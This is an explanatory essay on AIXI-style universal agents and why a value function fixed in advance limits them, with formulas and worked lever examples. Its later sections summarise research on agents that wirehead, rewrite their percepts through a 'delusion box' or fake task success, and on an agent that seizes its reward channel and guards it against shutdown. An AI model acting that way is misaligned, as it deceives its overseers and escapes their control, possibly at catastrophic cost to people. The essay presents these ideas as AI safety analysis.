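# Why a value function fixed in advance limits universal artificial agents

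## What is a universal agent, and who tells it what to want?

A universal agent is an idealised learner whose beliefs cover every environment that a computer program could simulate. It starts with no specific knowledge of its surroundings and learns from experience which of those environments it is in. The standard example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, introduced in 2000 and developed in a 2005 book. AIXI combines Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which predicts how a sequence will continue from how it began, with decision theory, which gives rules for choosing actions when only the probabilities of their results are known.

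Neither ingredient contains a goal. Someone has to supply one before the agent takes its first step, and it doesn't change afterwards. In *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues (2012) objected that a goal fixed in this way makes such agents less universal than they look. Understanding their objection requires knowing how AIXI is built and where the goal fits into it.

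### Actions, percepts and histories

At each discrete time step, the agent takes an action and the environment sends back a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives a limb movement as an example of an action and a camera image as an example of an observation. The reward is a number, and it can be very sparse. A chess-playing agent might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 after every other move.

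The history is the full sequence of actions and percepts so far, which AIXI keeps without summarising. A policy is a rule that takes any possible history and returns the next action. Leike and Hutter (2015) define it this way in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, while other authors let it return probabilities over actions.

A policy chooses each action based on the whole history, so learning needs no separate mechanism. An agent that acts differently at step 100 because of something it saw at step 3 is still following the same policy, which already specified what to do after each possible history. Much of ordinary reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards) assumes that the current state of the world contains everything relevant to what happens next. The theory of universal agents drops that assumption because the environment can be a program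 that makes step 100 depend on step 3.

### Beliefs before any experience

In this theory, an environment is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts. Hutter runs these programs on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can execute any program, so each program is a complete hypothesis about the world. AIXI considers all of them at once. It gives a program of length $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so a 10-bit program gets 1/1024 and an 11-bit program gets half that.

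The weight $2^{-\ell}$ is a fairly natural choice because it is the chance of producing one particular program of length $\ell$ by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The prior probability of a sequence of percepts, called the universal prior, is then the chance that a machine running on random bits would print it. Hutter credits two philosophical principles for the prior's shape. Ockham's razor favours simple hypotheses, so short programs get more weight. Epicurus taught that one should keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence, so every program gets some weight.

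AIXI learns by elimination. After each percept, it drops every program that would have printed something else in response to the same actions, and the remaining programs keep their weights. This also works in noisy environments, because a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones. A coin, for example, is a mixture of programs that each contain a different sequence of heads and tails.

There is an equivalent way to do the bookkeeping which suits small examples better. Give each noisy environment a single weight, 2 to the minus the length of its shortest description. When a percept arrives, multiply each weight by the probability that the environment gave to that percept, then rescale so that the weights add up to one. This is Bayes' rule. (Some programs fall silent at some point and print nothing more, so the probabilities of the next percept can add up to less than one; the shortfall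 is called semimeasure loss, and one reading of it is a chance of death.)

One weakness of the prior is that it depends on program length, which varies with the machine that runs the program, just as the length of a text depends on its language. This hardly matters for plain prediction, since changing the machine changes the number of errors only by a constant. But Leike and Hutter proved that it can matter enormously for an agent that acts. For any computable policy, there is a universal machine under which AIXI follows that policy as long as it expects more than a small amount of reward from it, because its prior puts a high probability on getting zero reward forever if it deviates. AIXI's initial beliefs therefore also depend on somebody else's choice. Those beliefs respond to evidence, but an agent that never deviates because it expects zero reward won't collect the evidence that would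 correct it.

### The action rule

Hutter writes the simplest version of AIXI in one line. At step $k$, with a lifetime of $m$ steps, the agent takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[\, r_k + \cdots + r_m \,\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is the universal machine and $q$ is a program running on it. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would output exactly the percepts $o_1 r_1$ to $o_m r_m$ in response to the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The early part of this sequence is the actual history, so programs that contradict the past are excluded. The later part is one possible future, and the sum is the weight the agent's beliefs give to it.

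The square bracket adds up the rewards which that future would bring, from the present step to the last.

To its left, maxima and sums alternate. Each sum over $o$ and $r$ averages over the percepts that the environment might return, and each max picks the best action at that point. They must alternate because the agent will see each percept before it chooses again, so its plan can make each action depend on the percepts before it. The arg max returns the first action of the best plan. Proper probabilities would require dividing everything by the total weight of the surviving programs, but that divides every option by the same number, so it doesn't change the choice.

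Many versions have no fixed lifetime and instead give later rewards less weight, which is known as discounting. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that, in either form, the ideal policy does not account for the agent's own computation.

AIXI is incomputable, so any real machine can at best approximate it. Researchers study it as a limiting case. For example, in *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use it as a formal upper bound on machine intelligence when they ask how far AI might advance beyond human level.

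The bound means that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI does not collect the most reward in every environment, and no agent could. The comparison assumes that reward is what matters.

### Reward, utility and expected value

Only the part of the formula in square brackets makes one future better or worse than another. The rest concerns what will happen. Three notions are related to the bracketed part, and their names are sometimes mixed up in the literature.

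A reward function gives a number at each time step, and the agent adds these numbers up. A utility function is more flexible because it scores a whole history, or a state of the world, at once. For example, "visit every room exactly once" is easy to state as a score for a complete history, but a fixed reward per room cannot capture it, because the value of entering a room depends on whether the agent has been there before. A reward function that tracked past visits could still reward the agent at the end. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalises AIXI by replacing the sum of rewards with a utility function over histories.

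Expected value is the total reward or utility that an agent expects from a policy, so it depends on the agent's beliefs as well as on the standard.

Textbooks call this last quantity the value function. *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, on its page *Value of a Policy*, defines the value of a policy in terms of the discounted reward that the agent can expect from following it, and Leike and Hutter's definition is similar. Potapov and colleagues instead use "value function" for the standard by which outcomes are judged. Their example has two values, one for "alive" and one for "dead", and includes no forecast. In their sense, reward functions and utility functions are both value functions, and an agent computes the textbook quantity from a value function and its beliefs. Their complaint about an invariable value function would make little sense on the textbook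 reading, since expected values change with almost every percept.

### An example with two levers

Suppose an agent faces two levers, left and right. Pulling either one turns on a light, green or red. Green pays a reward of 1 and red pays 0. To keep the arithmetic small, let the agent consider only two environments:

- In environment A, the left lever gives green with probability 3/4 and the right lever with probability 1/4.
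- In environment B it is the other way round: 1/4 for left, 3/4 for right.

If the shortest program for A has 10 bits and the shortest for B has 11, the universal prior makes A twice as probable as B. Rescaled to sum to 1, their weights are 2/3 and 1/3.

The expected reward of one pull on the left lever is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 7/12, or about 0.58. For the right lever it is 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 3/4 = 5/12, or about 0.42, so the agent pulls left.

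The light is red. Red had a probability of 1/4 in environment A and 3/4 in B, so the new weights are in the ratio 2/3 × 1/4 to 1/3 × 3/4, which is 2 to 3. A now has weight 2/5 and B has 3/5. With these weights, left comes to 2/5 × 3/4 + 3/5 × 1/4 = 9/20 and right to 11/20, so this single percept makes the agent switch to the right lever.

The same numbers show what the alternation of max and sum is for. Suppose that before the first pull the agent plans for a lifetime of two pulls. Left comes first and brings 7/12 on average. If the light is green, A rises to 6/7 and the plan is to pull left again, for an expected 19/28; if it is red, the plan is to switch, for 11/20. Weighted by how likely each light is, the second pull is worth 5/8, and the two together come to 29/24, or about 1.21. Pulling left twice whatever happens would bring only 7/6, about 1.17. The difference is what the agent expects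 to gain by learning from the first light. (Both levers are equally informative here, so the agent has no reason to begin with the worse one just to find something out.)

In a variation of this example, only the rewards change after the red light. From the second pull on, both environments give a reward of 1 for red and 0 for green. The lights behave as before, and describing the new rewards lengthens both programs by the same amount, so the weights stay at 2/5 and 3/5. With these weights, the left lever gives red with probability 11/20 and the right lever with probability 9/20, so the agent pulls left.

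| Situation | Weight of A | Weight of B | Light that pays | Left | Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any pull | 2/3 | 1/3 | green | 0.58 | 0.42 | left |
| After left gave red | 2/5 | 3/5 | green | 0.45 | 0.55 | right |
| Same history, new rewards | 2/5 | 3/5 | red | 0.55 | 0.45 | left |

The agent learned something between the first and second rows. Its best action flipped between the second and third rows, even though it learned nothing about the levers. A utility function would have the same effect. For example, an agent that scores 1 for a history with two lights of the same colour, and 0 otherwise, would also stay with the left lever after seeing red.

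### Where the standard comes from

AIXI may seem to learn what to want. Genewein and colleagues describe an environment as a combination of dynamics and a reward function, and AIXI starts out uncertain about both. It has to pull levers to find out that a green light brings reward, much as it does to find out which lever turns the light green.

This is true, but AIXI is only learning another fact about the world, which is what the source rewards. The instruction to maximize the sum of its rewards was in place before the first percept, and no percept can change it. If the source rewards something that its owner never meant to encourage, AIXI will get very good at that. Wyeth and Hutter likewise describe AIXI as modelling only agents that "maximize an external reward signal".

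Practical approximations also learn how their environment works but are given their goals. Hutter reports that one such program, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned to play noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. It had to discover how each game worked, but not that winning was good, because that was built into the rewards.

An agent acting in the real world has no ready-made score to maximise, so someone has to design one. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot controlled by AIXI and suggests that its reward should combine its own "well-being", such as its battery level and the condition of its body parts, with rewards and punishments from teachers. The designer, not the robot, decides that these things matter. Wyeth and Hutter's more general agent gives the designer far more freedom in choosing a utility function. They see this as a possible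 advantage for safety, since they expect a pure reward maximiser to seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards the creators choose. But the utility function is still an input that the agent does not revise.

Hutter expected his robot to need a teacher at the start, because without one "it would simply run out of battery". Among the open questions he listed in the theory was whether such an agent could learn self-preservation or would need some of it built in.

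## In what sense is a fixed value function a restriction?

Potapov and colleagues at AIDEUS in Russia wanted to build much more than self-preservation into universal agents, including perception, planning, memory, attention and some understanding of other minds. Their doubts about value functions arose while they were working toward this goal.

Potapov and colleagues saw a gap between research on cognitive architectures and research on AIXI. Cognitive architectures are programs that combine separate modules for functions such as memory and planning, usually in imitation of the human mind. They run on real computers, but their learning algorithms can find only the kinds of pattern their programmers allowed for. AIXI can find any computable pattern, but only with unlimited computing power. Potapov and colleagues compared the architectures with the automata of earlier centuries, each of which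 carried out a single algorithm, and argued that no combination of limited modules would produce a universal intelligence.

So they proposed to start from a universal agent and make it efficient. They would add human cognitive functions as "cognitive bias", meaning starting beliefs that favour the regularities common in our world, together with heuristics that search the promising places first. For example, an unbiased agent looking for a program to explain an image has far more than $10^{100000}$ candidates to consider, while a biased one tries edges, surfaces and objects first. They thought an agent without any bias would probably have to repeat the whole of evolution. The agent remains universal as long as the bias only shifts weight between hypotheses and never rules one out.

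On this plan, each cognitive function except motivation is a shortcut to something that an unbiased agent could eventually reach anyway. The paper says that unbiased agents could eventually acquire a society's accumulated knowledge, but adds in brackets that this "may not be true for value functions". Bad beliefs usually lead to failed predictions, so experience can correct them. But an agent cannot learn from any percept that it is maximising the wrong thing, because it judges every outcome by the same value function.

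### The argument in steps

The complaint about value functions first appears as a single sentence in a list of doubts about AIXI. A later passage on motivation gives the reasons. Potapov and colleagues did not number their steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A universal agent maximises a value function that its designers fixed before it had any experience, and no experience changes that function.
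2. The designers therefore have to write it for an agent that knows nothing about the world.
3. If they state the goal directly, for example with one value for "alive" and one for "dead", a single agent cannot learn to pursue it, because it has never encountered the state that it should avoid.
4. If they use signals that normally accompany the goal, such as pleasure and the absence of pain, the agent can learn. But it will then maximise the signals, and it will make mistakes wherever they diverge from the goal.
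5. So nobody can precisely specify a goal like survival or friendliness in advance for an unbiased agent.

The conclusion is an either/or: the agent must be heavily biased from the start, or it must learn better value functions during its life.

The argument depends mainly on steps 3 and 4, which don't apply to every goal. A chess-playing agent can lose a thousand games and learn from each of them, so a simple reward for winning serves it well. The argument holds only for goals where failure is final or the available signals are poor substitutes for the goal itself. Potapov and colleagues work out the example of survival. For friendliness, they rely mostly on earlier work by Eliezer Yudkowsky.

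The conclusion is also weaker than the complaint that led to it. The argument rules out a fixed value function only in an agent with no built-in knowledge. A heavily biased agent could keep its first value function forever if it started out knowing enough about the world for that function to assign value to the right things.

It also assumes that an agent should do what its designers meant. By AIXI's own standard, an agent built to avoid pain that does so perfectly has not made a mistake, even if it dies as a result.

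### Three complaints in one word

Potapov and colleagues called a fixed value function restrictive and a "decrease of universality". An agent has universal beliefs if it gives some weight to every computable environment, but universality has no agreed definition for goals. "Restrictive" can also mean at least three different things here.

Some goals might be impossible to express as a sum of rewards, which is the only form AIXI accepts. A designer could not give AIXI such a goal even if they knew exactly what they wanted. Whether such goals exist is a question about which preferences a reward function or a utility function can represent, so theorems can settle it.

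A goal might also be expressible in principle even though nobody can write it down beforehand. The survival example is a case of this. The relevant evidence concerns what agents do with imperfect value functions: formal results on death in AIXI-like agents, work on agents that take control of their own reward signal, and experiments in which simulated evolution searches for reward functions that no designer would have chosen.

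Finally, the goal cannot change. The agent will keep pursuing it even if the designers discover that they made a mistake or circumstances make a once sensible goal pointless. This objection relates to research on agents that are uncertain about the right utility function and learn about it from evidence. It also raises the difficult question of what would make a later value function better than an earlier one.

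Addressing one complaint may not address the others. For example, a designer who could choose any conceivable utility function would still have to choose a single one, and do so before the agent's first step.

### Which goals fit into a sum of rewards?

In 2004, Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which states that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a number that the agent receives. If this is true, AIXI's format doesn't exclude any goals or purposes.

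Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the conditions under which it holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between gambles, where a gamble assigns probabilities to histories. "A 70% chance of this history, otherwise that one" is a gamble. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already proved in the 1940s that preferences between gambles match the ranking by expected utility, for some utility function, exactly when they meet four conditions:

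- Completeness: for any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, that remains so when the same chance of a third gamble C replaces part of each.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

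Getting from this utility function to rewards takes one more line. Let $h$ be a history, let $t$ be one further step, and write $h \cdot t$ for the longer history. Pay the agent the change in utility:

$$r(t;h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

When the agent adds up these rewards, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the final history minus the utility of the empty history. The utility of the empty history is the same for every policy. So the four conditions are enough for the reward hypothesis if the reward for each step may depend on everything that came before.

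The two-lever agent whose goal is two lights of the same colour illustrates this. It gets a reward of 0 after the first light. After the second, it gets 1 if the colours match and 0 otherwise, so whoever gives the rewards has to remember the first light's colour.

Most of reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step. These cannot express the same goal of making the second light match the first. Suppose a green light always gives a reward of $g$ and a red light a reward of $r$, and the first light determines how heavily the second reward counts. The agent should want green after green, which requires $g > r$, but it should also want red after red, which requires $r > g$.

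Bowling and colleagues found the exact condition that such goals violate. Their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, means that placing the same step in front of two histories can shrink the difference in value between them, by a factor that depends only on that step, but can never reverse it. Preferences meet all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward function $r$ and a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 exist such that

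$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with the step $t$ in front of it. In the example, putting a green or a red light in front reverses which second light is better, so no $\gamma$ will do.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had earlier found many tasks of this kind in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagine a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through rewards alone. She cannot tell Bob to "always move in the same direction" on a grid if the reward depends only on his current square and move. A smaller example has two states and two actions, and Alice accepts only the two policies that take different actions in the two states. If both policies are optimal, both actions must be equally good in each state, so the policies that repeat one action, which Alice rejects, are optimal too.

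Sets of acceptable policies that no reward function can express are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions, and checked whether some reward function made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no such reward function.

This applies less to AIXI than it may seem. Wyeth and Hutter note that results on the reward hypothesis typically rest on Markov assumptions, which their setting lacks. AIXI's rewards come from the environment and can depend on the whole history, so a reward source that recorded the first move could easily reward the agent for keeping to that direction, though somebody has to build such a source.

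Abel and colleagues proved that Alice, the designer, can express some tasks in each of several environments separately, but not with a single reward function that works in all of them. For such a task, she would have to know which environment Bob, her agent, will inhabit. The designer of a universal agent does not know this, so the result also bears on how hard it is to specify a goal in advance, although the proof covers only Markov rewards.

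### Goals that break the axioms

Memory does not help with goals that violate the first four conditions. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question one of these conditions, completeness. Someone may be unable to rank happiness against justice, or a walk on the beach against breakfast. Being unable to rank two things is different from finding them equally good, and a reward function cannot represent this difference. They recommend that researchers stay open to other ways of describing goals.

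Bowling and colleagues show that independence also fails for a more everyday kind of goal, maximising one quantity while keeping the average of another within a limit. In this made-up example, a self-driving taxi must save its passengers as much time as possible while using no more than 10 units of energy on average. Plan A saves 5 minutes and uses 8 units. Plan B saves 9 minutes but uses 12 units, which breaks the limit, so A is better.

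Suppose a coin is flipped before the trip, and on tails the taxi stays in the depot, where it saves no time and uses no energy. Plan A then saves an average of 2.5 minutes and uses 4 units of energy, while plan B saves 4.5 minutes and uses 6 units. Both are within the limit, so B is now better, even though the coin gives both plans the same chance of leaving the taxi in the depot.

Engineers often set budgets for averages, so it seems too quick to defend AIXI by saying that such preferences are incoherent and that nobody should want an agent to have them. A designer can replace the limit with a penalty for each unit of energy. This is often good enough, but it is a different goal, because the taxi will then exceed its budget whenever the time saved is worth the penalty. These exclusions apply to any agent that maximises expected utility, so they remain when a utility function replaces the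 rewards.

### AIXI with a general utility function

If a sum of rewards is too narrow a format, the designer can score histories directly. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes an agent that assigns every finite history a utility between 0 and 1 and discounts future utilities. AIXI is the special case in which the utility comes from a reward. Wyeth and Hutter extended the idea to complete histories, including infinite ones, and proved under what conditions this works.

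Their agent keeps AIXI's beliefs, which they write as a weighted mixture $\xi$ of environments. Together with a policy $\pi$, these beliefs give a probability distribution $P_{\xi^\pi}$ over complete histories. The agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \int u \; dP_{\xi^{\pi}}$$

The integral averages the utility function $u$ over all histories, weighted by their probabilities. Percepts no longer have to contain a reward. Because some programs in the mixture stop producing output, $u$ must also assign a value to histories that end.

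The designer may choose any continuous $u$. Roughly, this means that the very distant future makes very little difference to the score. For any infinite history and any positive margin, there must be a step after which no continuation could change the score by more than that margin. Discounted sums of bounded rewards are continuous because the total weight of the later rewards shrinks towards zero, so ordinary AIXI with discounting is included.

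Wyeth and Hutter give an example of what goes wrong without continuity. An agent can press a button at any step. If it first presses at step $t$, it gets a reward of $1 - 1/t$, and nothing else gives any reward. Rewards are not discounted. Pressing first at step 2 gives 0.5, at step 10 gives 0.9 and at step 100 gives 0.99. Waiting one more step always gives a larger reward, so no policy that presses the button is optimal. An agent that always waits for the larger reward never presses and gets 0, so that policy isn't optimal either.

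This utility function isn't continuous, because waiting forever scores 0, while a history identical to it for the first million steps can score more than 0.999999. Discounting solves the problem. If each step counts half as much as the one before, the best time to press is step 2.

An optimal policy always exists when the utility function is continuous. Wyeth and Hutter derive this from continuity and the compactness of the space of histories, which here amounts to having finitely many possible actions and percepts at each step. In outline, only finitely many plans exist for the first $n$ steps, so one of them is best. Continuity and finiteness together ensure that, for a large enough $n$, what happens after step $n$ hardly matters in any history, so the best $n$-step plan comes as close as one likes to the highest possible score.

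As $n$ grows, we get infinitely many best plans, and infinitely many of them must share the same first action. Infinitely many of those also agree on how to respond to each first percept, and so on. Following the shared choices gives a complete policy, and continuity guarantees that it achieves the highest score. In the button example, the best $n$-step plan is to press at step $n$. The shared choice is then always to wait, and because continuity fails, the resulting policy scores 0.

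The condition does exclude some goals, such as living forever, if success scores 1 and failure scores 0. A life that matches an endless one for a million steps and then ends still scores 0. An optimal policy may exist anyway, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. A designer can avoid this problem by instead giving the agent a small, shrinking bonus for each step it stays alive. So AIXI can have survival as its goal, or something very close to it. The difficulty Potapov and colleagues raised is how an agent with that goal would learn to achieve it.

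Continuity also puts an upper limit on utility, since there are only finitely many actions and percepts. This rules out an agent that gains one unit of utility per paperclip without limit. Few people would object to excluding such an agent, and there is an independent reason to do so. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) proves that, under assumptions it calls mostly plausible, an unbounded utility function leaves the expected utility of every policy undefined. A program's weight halves with each additional bit, but short programs can describe amounts of utility that grow far faster than the weights shrink, so the weighted sum does not converge.

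### Every agent maximises something

The formal claim can be extended to every agent, but then it stops being useful. In an early version of *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) remarked that any agent can be written as a utility maximiser. The utility function is 1 if every action in the history is the one that the agent would have taken, and 0 otherwise, so the agent's own behaviour maximises it. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* discusses the same point with the example of a creature that just twitches, which also maximises some utility function.

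Dewey's function is not continuous over infinite histories, because one wrong action after a million correct ones takes the score from 1 to 0. A function that instead gives half a point if the first action matches, a quarter if the second does, and so on, is continuous, so Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI can use it to reproduce any agent whose actions follow from its history.

A fixed utility function can describe the behaviour even of an agent that changes its goals. Suppose an agent collects stamps until it has a conversation at step 500, then devotes itself to medicine. Its behaviour maximises a single fixed utility function that favours stamps before such conversations and medicine after them. A fixed utility function therefore excludes no behaviour that a changing one would allow. The complaint about a "decrease of universality" is wrong if it means that some behaviour is out of reach.

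But this proves little, because Dewey's function contains a complete description of the agent, so nobody can write it without already knowing what the agent should do in every situation. Calling it a "utility" function doesn't help explain or predict the agent's choices. Similarly, to write the stamp collector's function, a designer must know in advance which conversations should change the agent's mind, and in what direction.

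The axioms don't provide a goal either. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that an AI model can satisfy the axioms of rationality while pursuing misaligned objectives. Bowling and colleagues have an efficient algorithm that turns preferences into a reward function, but it needs the preferences as input. They distinguish the agent's goals from a designer's, and note that in practice the preferences often come from the designer, who may observe more than the agent does.

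General utility functions largely answer the complaint that some goals cannot be expressed, though they still can't express incomparable values, limits on averages or certain goals about the infinite future. If anything, they make the designer's task larger, because a utility function has to score every possible history before the agent acts. Even the small world of two levers and two lights has more than a trillion possible histories of 20 steps.

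## Why is it hard to write a goal for an agent that has learned nothing yet?

A designer with a trillion histories to score would write a rule, such as "score 1 for each step on which everyone in the building is safe, and 0 otherwise", rather than score each history separately. But a program can apply a rule only if it can compute the terms in it, and a universal agent starts out with little more than a list of possible actions and a format for percepts. If the percepts are camera images, the designer would have to define "safe" as a pattern of pixels across every sequence of images the camera might record.

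The two-lever agent avoided this problem because its percept included the colour of the light, but most things people care about are not part of an agent's percepts. Potapov and Rodionov (2013) wrote in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* that a safe value function has to refer to high-level notions grounded in the real world, and that a "newborn" agent has no access to such notions. The agent may form them later, but it needs a goal from its first step.

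Typing the goal in as a sentence doesn't solve this. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, the AI safety researcher says he has seen no convincing proposal for how the program that selects actions should use that sentence, though he doesn't think it is impossible. An agent like AIXI would treat the sentence as one more percept to predict. Even after it had learned to understand the sentence, it would have no reason to follow it unless doing so brought reward.

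### Nowhere to attach a value

Waiting to write the goal until AIXI has learned more would not help much. Suppose AIXI has watched a hospital for years and predicts very well what its camera will show. One program that still fits its history might simulate the hospital atom by atom, while another might store a few hundred shapes and some rules for how they move. AIXI uses only the programs' outputs and lengths. Neither program has to contain a variable labelled "patient", and even if both did, it would be in a different place in each.

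Potapov and Rodionov call these models "holistic". The models share no set of states to which a designer could attach human values, so AIXI assigns value only to the predicted rewards. Even for a goal of survival, someone must specify which arrangements of the world count as the agent being alive, in models that may not represent its hardware at all.

Potapov and Rodionov also refer to the complexity of human values, a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, raised in 2011. Arbital's *Complexity of value* illustrates it with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth wanting for their own sake, including life, happiness, knowledge, beauty and friendship. According to the complexity of value thesis, nobody could encode the list in one page of Python, because it has many entries and many of them would need long definitions to separate the valuable forms from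 the worthless ones. An agent whose goal includes pleasure but omits the rest might turn people into "blobs of perpetual orgasm", an example from LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value*.

LessWrong's *Complexity of value* contrasts specifying values with finding the truth. An AI that learns to answer many kinds of question correctly will probably contain some general method that also works on new kinds. If values have no such simple core, an AI that behaves well in situations A, B and C may still behave badly in D. Likewise, in the theory of universal agents, one short rule, "weigh every program by its length", gives an agent beliefs about every computable environment, but nobody has a comparable rule for values.

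The thesis is plausible but unproven, and according to Arbital's page, a definite answer would depend on first settling what makes something good. How much the thesis matters in practice also depends on what the agent already knows. The LessWrong Wiki states the thesis in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something from scratch. A description can be much shorter if it can refer to things its reader already knows. "Keep John Smith healthy" is a short instruction for a nurse because she already knows what people and illnesses are. So the argument from complexity is strongest when the agent has learned nothing, and a good world model might supply most of the missing detail.

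### Sending a signal instead

A designer can avoid defining concepts such as "safe" by sending the agent a reward, a number it can read without having any concepts. A teacher who understands what "safe" means presses a button to give the reward, and the agent can gradually work out what makes the teacher press it.

An agent may find ways to get its reward that its designers did not intend. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau mention a robot that is rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. Its designers hope that it will explore, but turning in circles is an optimal solution. Ring and Orseau then consider a more general shortcut they call the delusion box, which is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own percepts before it receives them.

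Each action now has one part that goes out to the world as usual and another that is a small program for the box. The world sends back a percept, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. At first the box changes nothing. The agent doesn't initially know that it has a box, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to become sufficiently confident of this for their argument to hold.

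Take an agent that maximises reward, where rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to having a delusion box, and let $r$ be its average reward if it has one but leaves it alone. Programming the box to show a constant reward of 1 is worth at least $P$ per step, since the worst case is that there is no box and the attempt brings nothing. Leaving the box alone is worth at most $P r + (1-P)$, since the best case is that there is no box and honest work brings the full reward of 1. The agent therefore uses the box if

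$$P > P r + (1-P), \quad \text{that is,} \quad P > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

Both bounds are as unfavourable to the box as possible, so the agent will switch no later than this point. Under the less extreme assumption that honest work brings $r$ whether or not the box exists, the box is better as soon as $P$ exceeds $r$.

| Average reward without the box | Agent certainly uses the box above | If honest work pays the same with no box |
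|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

An agent that knows it is in environment A of the lever example gets a reward of 0.75 per pull, so it will use the box once it is more than 80% sure that the box exists. Increasing the reward for honest work raises this threshold, but the threshold stays below 100% unless honest work brings the maximum reward.

Replacing rewards with a goal makes little difference if the agent judges success by what it observes. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached the goal, and that utility halves with each step of delay. Suppose a robot needs 10 steps to fetch a cup, but in 3 steps it can try to fake success by displaying a recording of a fetched cup, which works with probability $P$. Fetching the cup is worth at most $2^{-10}$ and faking it at least $P \times 2^{-3}$,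 so the robot fakes it once $P$ exceeds $2^{-7}$, or 1/128. In general the threshold is $2^{n-l}$, where $n$ is the number of steps to fake success and $l$ the number to achieve it, so a strong preference for early success makes even an unlikely shortcut attractive.

The prediction-seeking agent gets a point whenever it correctly predicts its next percept. The expected number of errors it makes before settling on a hypothesis is roughly the negative base-2 logarithm of that hypothesis's prior probability. "There is some delusion box" is more probable than any one complicated world containing a box, because it covers all such worlds. If the broad hypothesis has a prior weight of $2^{-20}$ and the true world $2^{-1000}$, the agent makes about 20 errors before concluding that it has a box, but about 1,000 before learning how the world behind the box works. Once it assigns more than half of its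 belief to worlds with a box, it programs the box to show something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros.

Ring and Orseau argue that, of their four agents, only the one that seeks knowledge would not consistently use the box. The reward seeker can use it to alter its reward and still see everything else. The other two must replace the observations by which they judge success, so they can no longer see the real environment.

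Hibbard (2013) points out in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that the reward seeker's situation matches a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a bar to send current into the reward centres of their brains. This behaviour is called wireheading.

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments", not theorems and proofs. The inequality is simple algebra, but in the argument around it they assume that the agent learns about the box and that using it has no further consequences. An agent with one of Leike and Hutter's bad priors might never try the box, because it expects zero reward forever if it does. Using the box would probably also have further consequences in reality, since people would probably unplug a robot that stared at a recording of a cup.

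### Taking control of the reward

An agent that plans far ahead would take that response into account. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) analyse an agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. In an interview, Cohen uses a thought experiment that removes every difficulty about what people value. In it, a device always correctly displays, as a number between 0 and 1, how good the world is compared with how good it could be. A camera films the number, a program reads it, and the agent receives it as its reward.

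Two hypotheses explain the agent's past rewards equally well. The reward is the number on the device under the distal model, and the number in the camera's image under the proximal model. The agent can test them by holding a paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. No observation can refute the proximal model in this way, because the agent learns about its reward only through the camera.

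Cohen and his co-authors need six assumptions to get from this ambiguity to a catastrophe:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking of hypotheses about its environment.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what information is worth.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the proximal model.
4. It can test the two models cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough kinds of action available can probably manage it.
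6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one at a game that it is possible to win.

The first four lead the agent to run the test and adopt the proximal model. The last two concern what happens next, when the agent's best plan is to secure the camera against all interference, including from people who would switch the agent off. It never has enough security, because even reducing the chance of losing control from one in a million to one in ten million increases its expected reward. Cohen and Hutter told readers of The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

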